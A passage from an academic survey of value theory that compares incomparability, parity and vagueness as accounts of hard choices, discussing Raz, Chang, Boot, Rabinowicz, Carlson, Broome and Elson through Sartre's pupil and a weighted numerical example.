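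The piano example is harder to answer, but no theory could provide the justification it requires. If neither pianist is better, nothing about their talent could justify choosing Anastice over Beatrice. The same would be true if they had tied, and judges break ties without acting irrationally. Maximality does, however, need to be restricted to options that the covering consideration applies to. The number four is not worse than the colour blue for tastiness, but that is no reason to choose it for lunch. With that restriction, the rule supports the modest claim that you did nothing wrong in choosing Anastice, and wouldn't have if you had chosen Beatrice.

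### Rough matches

Maximality shows how someone can act when no comparison holds, but it does not show that none holds. Some gaps look more like imprecise comparisons than missing ones. If Parfit's novelist and poet were competing for a literary prize, a judge might well call them close rivals. Chang reports that Parfit thought two poets can be compared more precisely than a poet and a historian, which means that the poet and the historian can still be compared, though less precisely.

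A defender of Raz can explain part of this impression by comparing each writer with others. Both are better than any hack and worse than Shakespeare, so they occupy the same broad region even if no relation holds between them. In the numerical example, an option scoring (8, 8) beats both leaving at (7, 3) and staying at (3, 7) because it is higher on both goods, and an option scoring (2, 2) loses to both because it is lower on both. Neither result requires weighing the cause against care.

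But this explanation is incomplete. An option that scores (3, 3.1) serves the national cause far worse than leaving does, and the mother very slightly better. Leaving seems clearly better overall, though not on both goods. Raz could accept that judgment, because he allowed that a large amount of one good may be better than a certain amount of another even when a smaller amount of the first is incomparable with it. Since he accepted some trade-offs between very different goods, he needs to explain why comparison fails when the advantages become more even. Chang's chaining argument for parity exploits this weakness.

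### Whether parity would help the chooser

Even if Raz is wrong and such pairs are comparable, the person choosing may gain little. Boot distinguishes three ways reasons can support a choice. A choice is permissible if the chosen option is not worse, indifferent if the options are equally good, and required if the chosen option is better. These definitions give the following results for two options, A and B.

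| Relation | Either choice permissible? | Does it not matter which? | Is one choice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | No | No | Yes, A |
| Equally good | Yes | Yes | No |
| On a par | Yes | No | No |
| Incomparable | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows are the same. Boot concludes that the choice is difficult because all three ordinary relations fail, which he calls "3NT", for "triply not true". Explaining that failure as parity does not make the choice easier, just as a new explanation of an untreatable disease does not cure it. Under either parity or incomparability, the chooser decides by will, and Boot calls the result arbitrary and incompletely justified.

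This challenges Chang's claim that parity gives practical reason a "voice" in hard cases. But the table assumes that an option is permissible if it is "not worse". Chang can reply that parity permits either choice, whereas incomparability leaves open whether either is permissible. Boot notes that Chang herself wavers on this point. In a 2005 article she lists incomparability among the cases where either choice is permissible, and two pages later she says that reason then gives no answer. If the defence of maximality above is right, Boot's challenge succeeds. If it is wrong, parity has only a small advantage, since someone who learns that two careers are on a par still does not know which to take.

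Boot thinks individuals can usually live with incomparability, because choices that reasons leave open let them shape their own lives. He is more worried about collective decisions, such as whether to adopt a policy that favours economic growth or one that favours the environment. The options have very different consequences, and a society without a consensus usually has no single will that could settle the matter.

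## Parity as a fourth relation of value

The case for incomparability depends on there being no fourth relation. Chang argues that there is one, parity, and that many gaps are instances of it.

We cannot settle how many value relations there are by defining "comparable" as "better, worse or equally good". Chang argues this by imagining a philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who calls two things incomparable whenever neither is better. He has overlooked equality, not just used a word in a private way. People who recognise three relations might likewise have overlooked a fourth.

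### The chaining argument

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither is more creative than the other and that, by the small-improvement argument, they are not equally creative either. Now imagine a very bad sculptor, whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Imagine also a long line of sculptors leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next by a small amount in one respect of creativity and matches him in all the others. The argument has four premises:

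1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi.
3. A series of small changes, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.

If we apply premise 4 at each step up the line, we conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. By premise 1, none of the three ordinary relations holds between them, so some fourth relation does.

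Most of the dispute concerns premise 4, the small-step principle. Chang finds it hard to believe that a slight change to one of two very different careers, in a single respect, could make them incomparable. Comparable things have some difference in value, even if it is zero, while incomparable things don't have even a difference of zero, so the slight change would have to remove the difference altogether.

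The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, it would not need the series, because Mozart and Michelangelo are each comparable with Talentlessi. But defenders of incomparability have no reason to accept that assumption, since two incomparable options can both be better than a third.

The choice facing Sartre's pupil shows what the small-step principle excludes. In the numerical example, leaving scores (7, 3), and the weight w on the national cause is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a very poor way of staying scores (3, 3.1), and its score for his mother's care rises by about 0.1 at a time until it reaches (3, 7). Leaving is better at every weight while staying scores (3, 5.6) or less. At (3, 5.7), staying is better if w is 0.4 but leaving is still better if w is 0.6, so the two options now form a gap. That one step has ended the comparison if gaps are cases of incomparability,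 but has only replaced one comparative relation with another if they are cases of parity.

Small steps matter on the parity reading too, since some step must turn a worse option into one that is on a par with the other. The principle therefore has to rest on the specific thought that becoming incomparable is a far greater change than moving from one comparative relation to another, rather than on a general feeling that small changes make no difference.

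### Where small steps preserve comparability

Chang limits the principle to comparisons in which we can balance one respect against another, because it can fail where we cannot. Suppose that nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. States that give us (10, 9) and (9, 10) are then incomparable. Raising your score in the second state from 9 to 10 makes it (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small change makes the two states comparable.

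A series of small changes can also introduce a new value. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600, then the average income of the richest 1 per cent of American households. Somewhere on the way the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter to the comparison with a career in hang gliding, so the steps no longer differ only in salary. Chang suggests giving the earlier careers some, but less, of the new value, or running two shorter series, one that improves the legal career and one that worsens the other. The argument needs only one pair of options for which the problem does not arise.

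Boot thinks the principle fails even with these limits. He scores careers on salary and working environment, giving career A (10, 5), career B (5, 10) and a poor career C (1, 5). C is worse than B on both counts, so comparing them requires no trade-off. But once C's salary rises above 5, C is better than B on salary and worse on environment. Comparing them then requires a trade-off, and whether such trade-offs are possible is the question in dispute.

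The series could instead start from a career that already pays slightly more than B. Boot replies that we can ignore a difference of a few cents, so we still have not weighed salary against environment. If the difference is large enough to matter, as with a career scoring (6, 5), we cannot call that career worse than B without assuming that a large gain in environment outweighs a small gain in salary.

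This objection helps someone who rejects all trade-offs between different goods, but not Raz, who accepted some. For him, the series can begin with a genuine trade-off. Boot also points out that small steps can lead from a choice that reason settles to one that it leaves open. Defenders of parity agree, because they too think that reason leaves open the choice at the end of the series.

In *Parity and Comparability*, Henrik Andersson (2016) makes the related complaint that the principle may assume what Chang has to prove, and adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Chang's limits on the principle partly answer the second objection, since options may still be incomparable where no balancing is possible, but they do not answer the first. To apply the principle to Mozart and Michelangelo, we need to know that we can balance their gifts all the way up the series, and a defender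 of incomparability thinks that balancing fails before the end. Chang observes that no general rule seems to make such pairs incomparable, but balancing could fail without any such rule.

### Comparability and heaps

The chaining argument has the same form as a sorites, named from the Greek word for a heap. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so it seems to follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Philosophers blame this kind of argument on the vagueness of words like "rich".

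Chang points out that sound arguments can have this form too. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach this way is a natural number. The form is a problem only if the key word is vague. Chang doubts that "comparable" is vague, because things can be more or less bald but not more or less comparable, though she admits this may not be decisive.

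Her other defence is that for two things to be comparable is for some comparative relation to hold between them, so comparability can be vague only if it is vague whether one of those relations holds. If Mozart is definitely not better than Michelangelo, worse than him or equally good, then it can be unclear whether the two are comparable only if it is unclear whether some further relation holds between them. Anyone who says that this is unclear has already admitted that a fourth relation is possible.

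Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, describes a view that this defence does not rule out. On this view, Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, but some middling sculptors are borderline cases between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him. The relation "worse than" is therefore vague in the middle of the series, even though it definitely fails to hold at the end. Chang's further arguments against vagueness, such as the claim that arbitrary stipulation cannot settle a hard case, concern only Mozart and Michelangelo.

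The pupil's options fit this view well. The step from 5.6 to 5.7 ended comparability only because the range of weights began at exactly 0.4. The ends of a more realistic range would be blurred, so no single step would end comparability, though it could still have ended by the time the score for care reached 7.

Elson adds that a vague boundary would explain why the small-step principle is so plausible. The philosopher Crispin Wright called vague words "tolerant", meaning that some changes seem too small to affect whether the word applies. Losing a single hair never seems to make someone bald, and the small-step principle may appeal to us for the same reason.

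If the boundary is sharp instead, the argument is not a sorites, but one small step does end comparability, contrary to the small-step principle. Someone who believes in the boundary will therefore reject the principle, so proponents of the argument must defend the principle itself. Elson concludes that the chaining argument gives defenders of incomparability no new reason to change their minds. He does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. To show that it is a sorites, one would need to know independently that its conclusion is false, as we know that millionaires are rich.

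Elson's objection shows that the argument is not a proof. The case for parity then depends more on whether anyone can explain clearly what the relation is.

### A difference that favours neither side

In a later paper, *Hard Choices*, Chang describes parity as a kind of difference in value. A difference can favour one option or neither, and it can be zero or nonzero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is it greater than zero? |
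|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Incomparable options do not appear in the table because there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. Chang's example of parity is the tastiness of lemon sorbet and apple pie. Neither tastes better, but the difference between them is not zero, as it would be if they were equally tasty. According to *Hard Choices*, two options may be on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is not in the same neighbourhood as a generous slice of pie, so the pie is better.

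Parity is symmetrical, and nothing is on a par with itself. Like "neither better nor worse than", it is not transitive.

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the idea of a difference that favours neither side obscure. Chang had compared it to the absolute difference between 3 and 5, which is 2 in either direction, and to the distance between two cities. But 5 is greater than 3. Distance does not help either, because it belongs to the pair of cities, and neither has more of it than the other. Carlson considers whether the difference might concern the quality of value rather than its quantity. But if options with different qualities have no quantitative relation, it is natural to call them incomparable.

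*Hard Choices* partly answers this by saying that quality and quantity jointly determine the overall difference, so a large slice of pie can be better than a thimbleful of sorbet despite the difference in quality. But it does not explain what the size of a difference measures when neither option is better, which someone who does not already accept parity will probably want to know.

Parfit's idea of imprecise comparison is similar to parity but less radical. According to Chang, Parfit allowed both precise and rough versions of "better", "worse" and "equally good". That gives six relations, but any two comparable things still stand in a version of one of the familiar three. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang explains the contrast by starting from a standard view, on which units can always measure how much better one thing is than another and every ranking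 uses only the three ordinary relations. Imprecise comparison gives up the units but keeps the three relations, while parity adds a fourth.

### Parity as permission to prefer either option

According to Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008), Joshua Gert tried to explain parity by treating comparisons of value as judgments about which preferences are rationally required or permitted. On this account, A is better than B if we are required to prefer A. They are equally good if we are required to be indifferent, and on a par if we are permitted to prefer either one.

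Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. Rabinowicz accepts the basic idea but considers this model inadequate. The pupil's case shows one difficulty, if one option is better than another only when its whole range lies higher. Suppose that he can leave by a safer or a more dangerous route, and that he can stay with or without coal to heat his mother's flat. The safer route is better than the dangerous one, and staying with coal is better than staying without, but each route is on a par with each way of staying. These ranges cannot exist:

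- The safer route's range lies above the dangerous route's.
- The dangerous route's range must overlap with that of staying with coal.
- The range for staying with coal lies above the range for staying without it.

The safer route's range therefore lies wholly above the range for staying without coal, so the two cannot be on a par after all.

Rabinowicz instead considers all rationally permissible preference orderings, complete or incomplete. A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A above B, and the two are on a par if some rank A higher and others rank B higher. All the orderings can then rank the safer route above the dangerous one but differ in where they rank staying. In the numerical example, each weight would stand for one permissible set of priorities rather than one meaning of "better".

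This account yields many more than four relations. Someone comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. One or more of these four responses may be rationally permissible, and each possible combination is a different relation. This gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations, the number Andersson and Herlitz report.

| Attitudes that reason permits | Relation |
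|---|---|
| Preferring A only | A is better |
| Indifference only | Equally good |
| Preferring A or preferring B, with or without the other two attitudes | On a par |
| Preferring A or indifference | No ordinary name |
| No preference only | Incomparable |

Parity covers four of the fifteen combinations. The unnamed combination in the fourth row is a problem for Chang, who thinks better, worse, equally good and on a par are the only forms of comparability. Carlson notes that she gives little support for that claim.

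The preference account is clearer than talk of differences that favour neither side, but it also turns part of the dispute with Raz into one about words. Raz thinks that the pupil may rationally go or stay and that his will may settle which he does. If the pupil may also rationally prefer either option, the two are on a par by Rabinowicz's definition, and Raz could accept everything the definition implies while still calling them incomparable. *Hard Choices* expresses sympathy for the approach, but objects that it starts from a substantive theory of value, on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of certain attitudes.

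### Building parity out of "better"

Carlson defines parity using only the relation "better than". Option A is almost better than option B if A is not better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B, or A is better than everything that B is better than. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third option is better than one of them and almost better than the other. A mirror-image condition covers third options that are worse.

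In the numerical example, one option counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose leaving improves from (7, 3) to (7.8, 3.8). The improved option is better than the original, but it is not better than staying, because it ties with staying when w is 0.4. It scores at least as high as staying at every weight in the range, so anything better than the improved option is also better than staying. The improved option is therefore almost better than staying, and leaving and staying are on a par.

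Carlson's definition gives parity the right logical properties, including symmetry and non-transitivity. But he relies on a strengthened version of the chaining argument to show that options which meet the definition are always comparable. He claims only that, if parity exists, his definition says what it is. A defender of incomparability can agree that leaving and staying meet the definition but deny that this makes them comparable.

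Hsieh's account does not require a new relation of value. According to Andersson and Herlitz, he calls values that sort things into coarse grades "clumpy". Two things in the same clump are equally good, but they can appear to be on a par.

Hsieh's account has difficulty with premise 2 of the small-improvement argument, which requires the improved option to be better than the original. If the safer and more dangerous routes are in the same clump as staying, the account makes all three equally good. This is hard to accept for the pupil, whose safer route is better both for the cause and for his mother, though it may be acceptable for a slightly cheaper cup of tea. A defender of clumps could rank the two routes by a finer standard than the one for comparing leaving with staying, but then the premises of the argument would no longer use the same covering consideration.

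### Why "not worse" is weaker than "at least as good"

Parity also affects how we combine comparisons. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many authors write "not worse" in place of "at least as good". The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that, if there is parity or incomparability, this version is stronger and is false because it leads to circles of betterness.

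Suppose three people each have a career in law, law with a raise, or philosophy. For each of them, law with a raise is better than law, and philosophy is on a par with both.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a raise | Philosophy | Law |
| 2 | Law | Law with a raise | Philosophy |
| 3 | Philosophy | Law | Law with a raise |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for Ann, outcome 2 is better than outcome 3 for Ben, and outcome 3 is better than outcome 1 for Cal. In each comparison, the first outcome is not worse for the other two people. By the "not worse" principle, outcome 1 is therefore better than outcome 2, 2 is better than 3, and 3 is better than 1. The original principle avoids this cycle, because a career on a par with another is not at least as good as it. Hedden finds that influential arguments in population ethics and about collective action depend on the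 faulty "not worse" version.

### Commitment and drifting

Chang thinks that if parity is a distinct relation, it should call for a distinct kind of choice. *Hard Choices* matches each relation with a response. When one option is better, we should choose it. When two are equally good, we may pick either, for example by tossing a coin. When they are incomparable, reason gives no guidance and we can only "plump" for one. When they are on a par, we should commit or drift.

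To commit to an option is to put one's will behind some feature of it and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of a legal career. That security was already a reason to become a lawyer, but the commitment makes it a reason in a second way, and she may now have most reason to choose law. *Hard Choices* calls reasons that the will creates "will-based" and all other reasons "given". Will-based reasons can decide a choice only when the given reasons are on a par, so committing to murder cannot make it reasonable.

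A commitment differs from a promise in that no one else has to accept it. It also does not bind a person's future choices. You can commit to building a life with someone and undo the commitment a moment later, although you may by then have made promises that still hold.

To drift is to choose an option intentionally without putting one's will behind it. Someone might drift into law school because it is the easiest path or because it will please his parents. Chang regards this as rational too, since he is not acting against his given reasons. Most people drift into their hairstyles, while a fashion model might commit to one. But neither committing nor drifting binds later choices, so a series of such choices can leave a person with something worse than he could have had. Chang calls this normative leakage.

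On this account, Sartre's pupil has reasons on both sides before he chooses. If he commits to his mother's care, he gives himself a further reason to stay. *Hard Choices* contrasts this with Sartre's own view, on which there are no reasons before the choice and the pupil can only plump for one option. Chang's *Three Dogmas of Normativity* develops this emphasis on the agent into an "Activist View" of rationality, opposed to the usual "Passivist" one.

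Chang's argument that commitments can create reasons has three steps. First, commitments are not just beliefs, desires or plans, because they involve willing something to be a reason. Second, willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, much as stipulating the meaning of a word does. Third, no principle independent of the will plausibly turns such acts into reasons, so the will itself must be the source of those reasons. The move from presupposing success to succeeding is weak, since someone who curses an enemy also presupposes that curses can work.

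Even if commitments create reasons, they give the pupil no basis for choosing which commitment to make. His given reasons favour neither his mother nor the cause, so they cannot favour committing to one over the other. Chang accepts this and thinks people make themselves who they are by committing in such cases. Boot's complaint about arbitrariness still applies to the choice of commitment.

Raz also lets the will settle such choices, but Chang objects in *Hard Choices* to how he does it. Raz says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make choosing it rational. Chang replies that if the want was relevant from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it was not, he has replaced the original choice with a different one. A commitment avoids double counting because it creates a new reason. But a defender of Raz can ask why the will should have this power over options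 that are on a par but not over incomparable ones. Chang answers that choices between incomparable options lie outside practical reason, which Sen and other defenders of maximality deny.

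## Vagueness in the meaning of "better"

Raz and Chang disagree about whether a fourth relation holds in a gap, but they agree that the three ordinary ones do not. John Broome thinks this claim is too definite. On his view, "better" is vague, and it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to the options of Sartre's pupil.

### True on every sharpening

Broome's theory of vagueness is supervaluation, which Kit Fine set out in 1975. On this theory, a vague word such as "tall" has many sharpenings, each of which draws an exact line. One sharpening might count every man over 180 centimetres as tall, and another every man over 182. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and borderline otherwise.

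A man of 181 centimetres is tall on one of these sharpenings and not on the other, so "he is tall" is borderline. But "either he is tall or he is not" is true on both, so it is definitely true even though neither half is definitely true. Many people find that odd, but it lets Broome keep ordinary logic for vague words.

In the numerical example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "better". At every weight, exactly one of the three ordinary relations holds between leaving (L) and staying (S). So it is definitely true that one of them holds, though no particular one definitely does. Leaving by the safer route (L+) is definitely better than L, because it is better at every weight.

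This account still has to explain why the premises of the small-improvement argument seem true together when no sharpening makes them all true. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, note that people say of a borderline case, such as a man with thinning hair, that he is not bald, but not not bald either. This is a contradiction if taken literally, but speakers mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. If people hear the "not" in the premises in the same way, they are accepting only that neither L nor S is definitely better than the other and that L+ is not definitely better than S. Both claims are true in the numerical example.

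Dorr and colleagues also notice that philosophers who believe in gaps tend to hedge. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about which of two very different pains is worse, and Raz imagined a "small but definite improvement", as if the other comparison were indefinite. They also cite Chang, who once supposed only that we "rationally judge" neither of two careers to be better. This is weak evidence, since authors hedge for many reasons. Chang has also put the point more strongly, in her chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume, where she writes that in hard cases it seems determinate that none of the three relations holds.

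Another possible diagnosis is that the standard of comparison shifts during the argument. A hiring committee can call two candidates' CVs equally good without denying that one more course taught would have improved one of them. At that coarse standard L and S may be equally good, which makes premise 1 true. Attention to the safer route then introduces a finer standard, on which L+ is better than L. Premise 2 was a problem for Hsieh's clumps because they used one coarse standard throughout. On this diagnosis, each premise is true at some standard, but no single standard makes all three true.

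### Two borderlines

Broome thinks that comparatives in general have gaps, so he starts with colours. He compares one reddish orange with a range that runs from pure red at the top to bluish purple at the bottom. Colours near the top are definitely redder than the orange, colours near the bottom are definitely not, and some colours in between are borderline cases of "redder than the orange".

Similarly, colours near the bottom are definitely less red than the orange, colours near the top are definitely not, and there are borderline cases in between. The range therefore contains two borderlines, which could be positioned relative to each other in three ways.

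| Arrangement | The two borderlines | The middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | They coincide | Every borderline case of "redder" is also a borderline case of "less red" |
| Overlapping | They share some colours | Some colours are borderline cases of both, others of only one |
| Non-overlapping | They share no colours | Some colours are definitely neither redder nor less red than the orange |

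If the colours in the middle of the non-overlapping arrangement are also definitely not equally red, all three ordinary relations definitely fail. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness, and he calls a gap that consists only of vagueness soft incommensurateness. Incomparability and parity both make a gap hard, so an argument against hard gaps would count against both Raz and Chang.

In the numerical example, "better than staying" and "worse than staying" have almost exactly the same borderline cases. Let k be the amount added to both of L's scores. Every version of leaving with k strictly between −0.8 and 0.8 is a borderline case of both, but the endpoints are not. When k is exactly 0.8, leaving ties with staying at w = 0.4 and wins at every higher weight, so it is definitely not worse but also not definitely better.

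### The collapsing principle

In the 1990s Broome argued against hard gaps from what he called the collapsing principle:

*If X is definitely not F-er than Y, but Y is not definitely not F-er than X, then Y is definitely F-er than X.*

"F-er" stands for any comparative, such as "redder" or "better". Suppose it is false that X is better than Y, but not false that Y is better than X. Then Y has a higher standing than X, and Broome found it puzzling that this would not make Y better.

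Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, sets out how the principle excludes hard gaps, using a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary:

1. Suppose that the philosophy job forms a hard gap with every banking job that pays from $100,000 to $150,000.
2. Suppose also that the edge of this zone is vague, so that it is indeterminate whether the job at $151,000 still forms a hard gap with philosophy or is already better.
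3. The philosophy job is definitely not better than the job at $150,000, so it is definitely not better than the same job with a higher salary.
4. By step 2, the job at $151,000 is not definitely not better than philosophy.
5. By the collapsing principle, the job at $151,000 is definitely better than philosophy, which contradicts step 2.

So a hard zone must have sharp edges. At some exact salary, the banking job would go from definitely not better to definitely better, with no unclear cases. Broome found this unbelievable for a word like "better" and concluded that there are no hard zones. Defenders of hard zones could accept the sharp edges, but few would want to.

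### Large countries and unfinished statues

Carlson published a counterexample to the collapsing principle in 2004. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth or only equally good. The collapsing principle implies that Alf is definitely better.

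Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indefiniteness that the principle excludes. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu proposed restricting the principle to cases where it is clear which features count. Both replies depend on the relevance of rhetoric being unclear, but Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, found a counterexample without such unclarity.

Elson imagines that he prefers large countries as holiday destinations, but that size makes no further difference to him among large countries, or among countries that are not large. China, France and Ireland are equally attractive to him in every other respect. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. "Large" then has two relevant kinds of sharpening:

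| Sharpening | Ranking as destinations |
|---|---|
| France counts as large | China and France tied, then Ireland |
| France does not count as large | China, then France and Ireland tied |

France is better than Ireland on one sharpening, and Ireland is not better than France on either. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be large on every sharpening. Similarly, China is better than France on one sharpening, and France is not better than China on either, so China is definitely better than France. This requires France to be large on no sharpening. The principle thus leads from an ordinary borderline case to a contradiction.

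Broome accepted this counterexample in his 2022 chapter and stopped claiming that the principle is universally true. He added that the preference is highly contrived and he knew of no more natural property with the same feature. The example also contains no hard gap, because any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely equally good. He still thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

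Dorr and colleagues offer a less contrived case. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown on to a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. "Heavier than" is about as natural as a comparative can be. Broome could answer that the vagueness lies in what counts as the statue, not in "heavier", but his principle as stated has no exception for that.

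In all these cases, the two things tie on some sharpenings and one of them is better on others. The same happens in the numerical example, where the version of leaving with k = 0.8 ties with staying at one weight and is better at all the others. The collapsing principle would wrongly imply that this version is definitely better than staying.

Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle avoids the problem. Under the same conditions, it requires Y to be definitely either F-er than X or equally F. It correctly implies that France is definitely either better than Ireland or equally good. It still excludes hard gaps with vague edges, since the banking job at $151,000 would have to be definitely at least as good as the philosophy job.

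Broome still declines to use the weaker principle. He finds it unappealing in its own right, and thinks nobody has reason to keep it once the original principle is rejected. Carlson agrees with him, but Andersson and Herlitz do not. Supervaluation helps to explain Broome's reluctance. If every sharpening is a complete ranking, and X is not better than Y on any of them, then Y is at least as good as X on all of them. The weaker principle is then automatically true. But someone who believes in hard gaps thinks that the sharpenings of "better" themselves contain gaps, and so has no reason to accept the principle, which means it cannot serve as a premise that both sides share.

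### Degrees of being better

Broome now relies mainly on a different argument. As we move along the range from purple to red, the colours get redder, and the case for calling them redder than the orange also seems to get stronger. Vagueness can explain this. The case for applying a vague term to one borderline item is stronger than for another if the term applies to the first on every sharpening on which it applies to the second, and on some others as well.

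The safer route meets this condition in the numerical example. L beats S on 50 per cent of the range of weights, and L+ beats S on 62.5 per cent, including every weight at which L does. Neither is definitely better than staying, but L+ is closer to being so. If the gap were hard, L and L+ would both definitely not be better than staying, and the vagueness of "better" would not put either of them closer. Broome uses this result mainly in a puzzle about choices made on successive days.

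The percentages mean little because they depend on how we express the weights. If we use the ratio of the cause to care, running from 2/3 to 3/2, L wins on 60 per cent of the range and L+ on about 71 per cent. However we express the weights, L+ wins wherever L does and in some further places. Supervaluation supports that comparison, but not treating the shares as probabilities.

Broome calls the argument inconclusive. He once held that more sharpenings always mean a higher degree, but Henrik Andersson and Chang persuaded him otherwise. One colour can be redder than another even when both are definitely red, so degrees can have a source other than vagueness. A defender of hard gaps might therefore find another source for the degrees in this case. Rabinowicz's permissible preferences are an obvious candidate, since every permissible ordering that puts L above staying also puts L+ above staying,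 and some permissible orderings put only L+ above it.

Chang raises a different doubt, that careers may not form the series Broome's argument requires, in which each option is closer than the last to being definitely better. A small change can bring in a consideration that did not matter before, as with the lawyer whose salary lifts her into the upper class. A small improvement in one respect can also make the whole worse, because its value may depend on how its parts fit together. Chang also uses a series in her chaining argument, but she needs only one that works, whereas Broome wants a conclusion about every gap.

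This limits Broome's argument but does not defeat it. Wherever the small-improvement argument applies, there are at least two versions of an option, one better than the other, and we can fairly ask whether they compare differently with the alternative. But someone who feels that the safer route leaves the pupil's choice exactly as open as before will not accept that L+ has the stronger claim, and Broome's argument gives them little reason to change their mind.

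### Why add anything to vagueness?

Elson defends Broome's conclusion without using either formal argument. He tries to show that vagueness would produce gaps anyway, so anyone who believes in a further kind of gap has to explain why it is needed.

He begins with the vagueness of evaluative words. Suppose that a pauper, a merchant and a king each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper is not. If stinginess here depends only on wealth, and the merchant is borderline rich, then the merchant is also borderline stingy. Vagueness in the facts that a value depends on makes the value vague too.

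Comparisons involving several goods have a further source of vagueness, because the rate at which one good makes up for another is rarely exact. In Elson's example, Katie must choose between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. Suppose it is indeterminate whether price counts for 0.5 or 0.6 as much as adventure, and that Churchill is better at 0.5 and Florida at 0.6. Then neither trip is definitely better.

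This explains why gaps are common when each option is better in some way, since only then does the rate of exchange matter. Gaps disappear when one advantage is very large and the other very small. If Churchill cost only five kronor more than Florida and were far better in every other way, it would be better overall at every admissible rate. Very different options are rarely definitely equal, because their scores would have to be equal at every admissible rate.

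Raz thought incomparability came mainly from an incomplete definition of how different criteria contribute to value, and he treated the vagueness of language as a separate source. Elson replies that an incomplete rule for weighing criteria is just a vague rate of exchange. He considers a possible exception in sport, where officials might know only the order in which competitors finished each event. Then there would be no rate of exchange that could be vague. But sports usually assign points to each place, and if evaluation worked by order alone, every comparison with advantages on both sides would be a gap, when in fact many such comparisons are easy.

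Some of the gaps that Elson's account implies look unlike the familiar ones. Suppose a country's military strength depends only on how many men of military age it has, and men of 57 are borderline cases. One country has 20,000 more men of 57 than another, which has 10,000 more men of 50. The first country is ahead by 10,000 if the older men count and behind by 10,000 if they do not. This gap involves no competing goods, and the two countries definitely do not tie. Alf and Beth also form a gap on this account, though Beth is definitely not the better philosopher. Elson admits this is somewhat awkward, but he thinks these cases raise the same questions about what to choose as the familiar ones.

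Chang denies that a dispute over the rate of exchange between a value's components shows that the value is vague. She calls working out how to weigh the different parts of justice "the bread and butter of substantive normative theorizing". On her view, rival conceptions of justice are competing answers to a real question rather than different ways of making a word precise. This is a strong reply to the view that every plausible weight is a sharpening, but it is weaker against the view that argument can exclude some weights and that vagueness remains where argument cannot decide among the rest.

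Elson also assumes that his opponents have invented something unique to value, since he knows of nobody who believes in hard gaps elsewhere. Chang, however, suggests that a bicycle and a length of timber might be on a par in bulkiness, and she wonders whether an orangey red must be redder than, less red than or as red as a purplish red. If she is right about colours, Broome's opening example is already part of the dispute. But "bulky" and "red" are also vague words that combine several dimensions, so these cases extend the burden that Elson describes to more comparisons instead of removing it.

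### Hard gaps with vague edges

Without the collapsing principle, hard gaps and vagueness can coexist. Chang notes that Rabinowicz's account of value relations allows for both, and so does her own. On Rabinowicz's account, value relations depend on which preference orderings are permissible, and that may be vague.

To see what this would look like, suppose that the pupil may rationally give the national cause any weight within a range, and that the ends of the range are vague. The lower end lies somewhere from 0.38 to 0.42, and the upper end somewhere from 0.58 to 0.62. If we add k to both of L's scores, the results are:

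| k | Leaving compared with staying |
|---|---|
| Above 0.96 | Definitely better |
| Between 0.64 and 0.96 | Borderline between better and on a par |
| Between −0.64 and 0.64 | Definitely on a par |
| Between −0.96 and −0.64 | Borderline between on a par and worse |
| Below −0.96 | Definitely worse |

This is Broome's non-overlapping arrangement, with a hard gap in the middle and vagueness on either side. The collapsing principle would exclude it. When k is 0.8, staying is definitely not better than leaving and leaving may be better than staying, so the principle would make leaving definitely better. Broome has since given up the principle as a general truth, and without it the model contains no contradiction.

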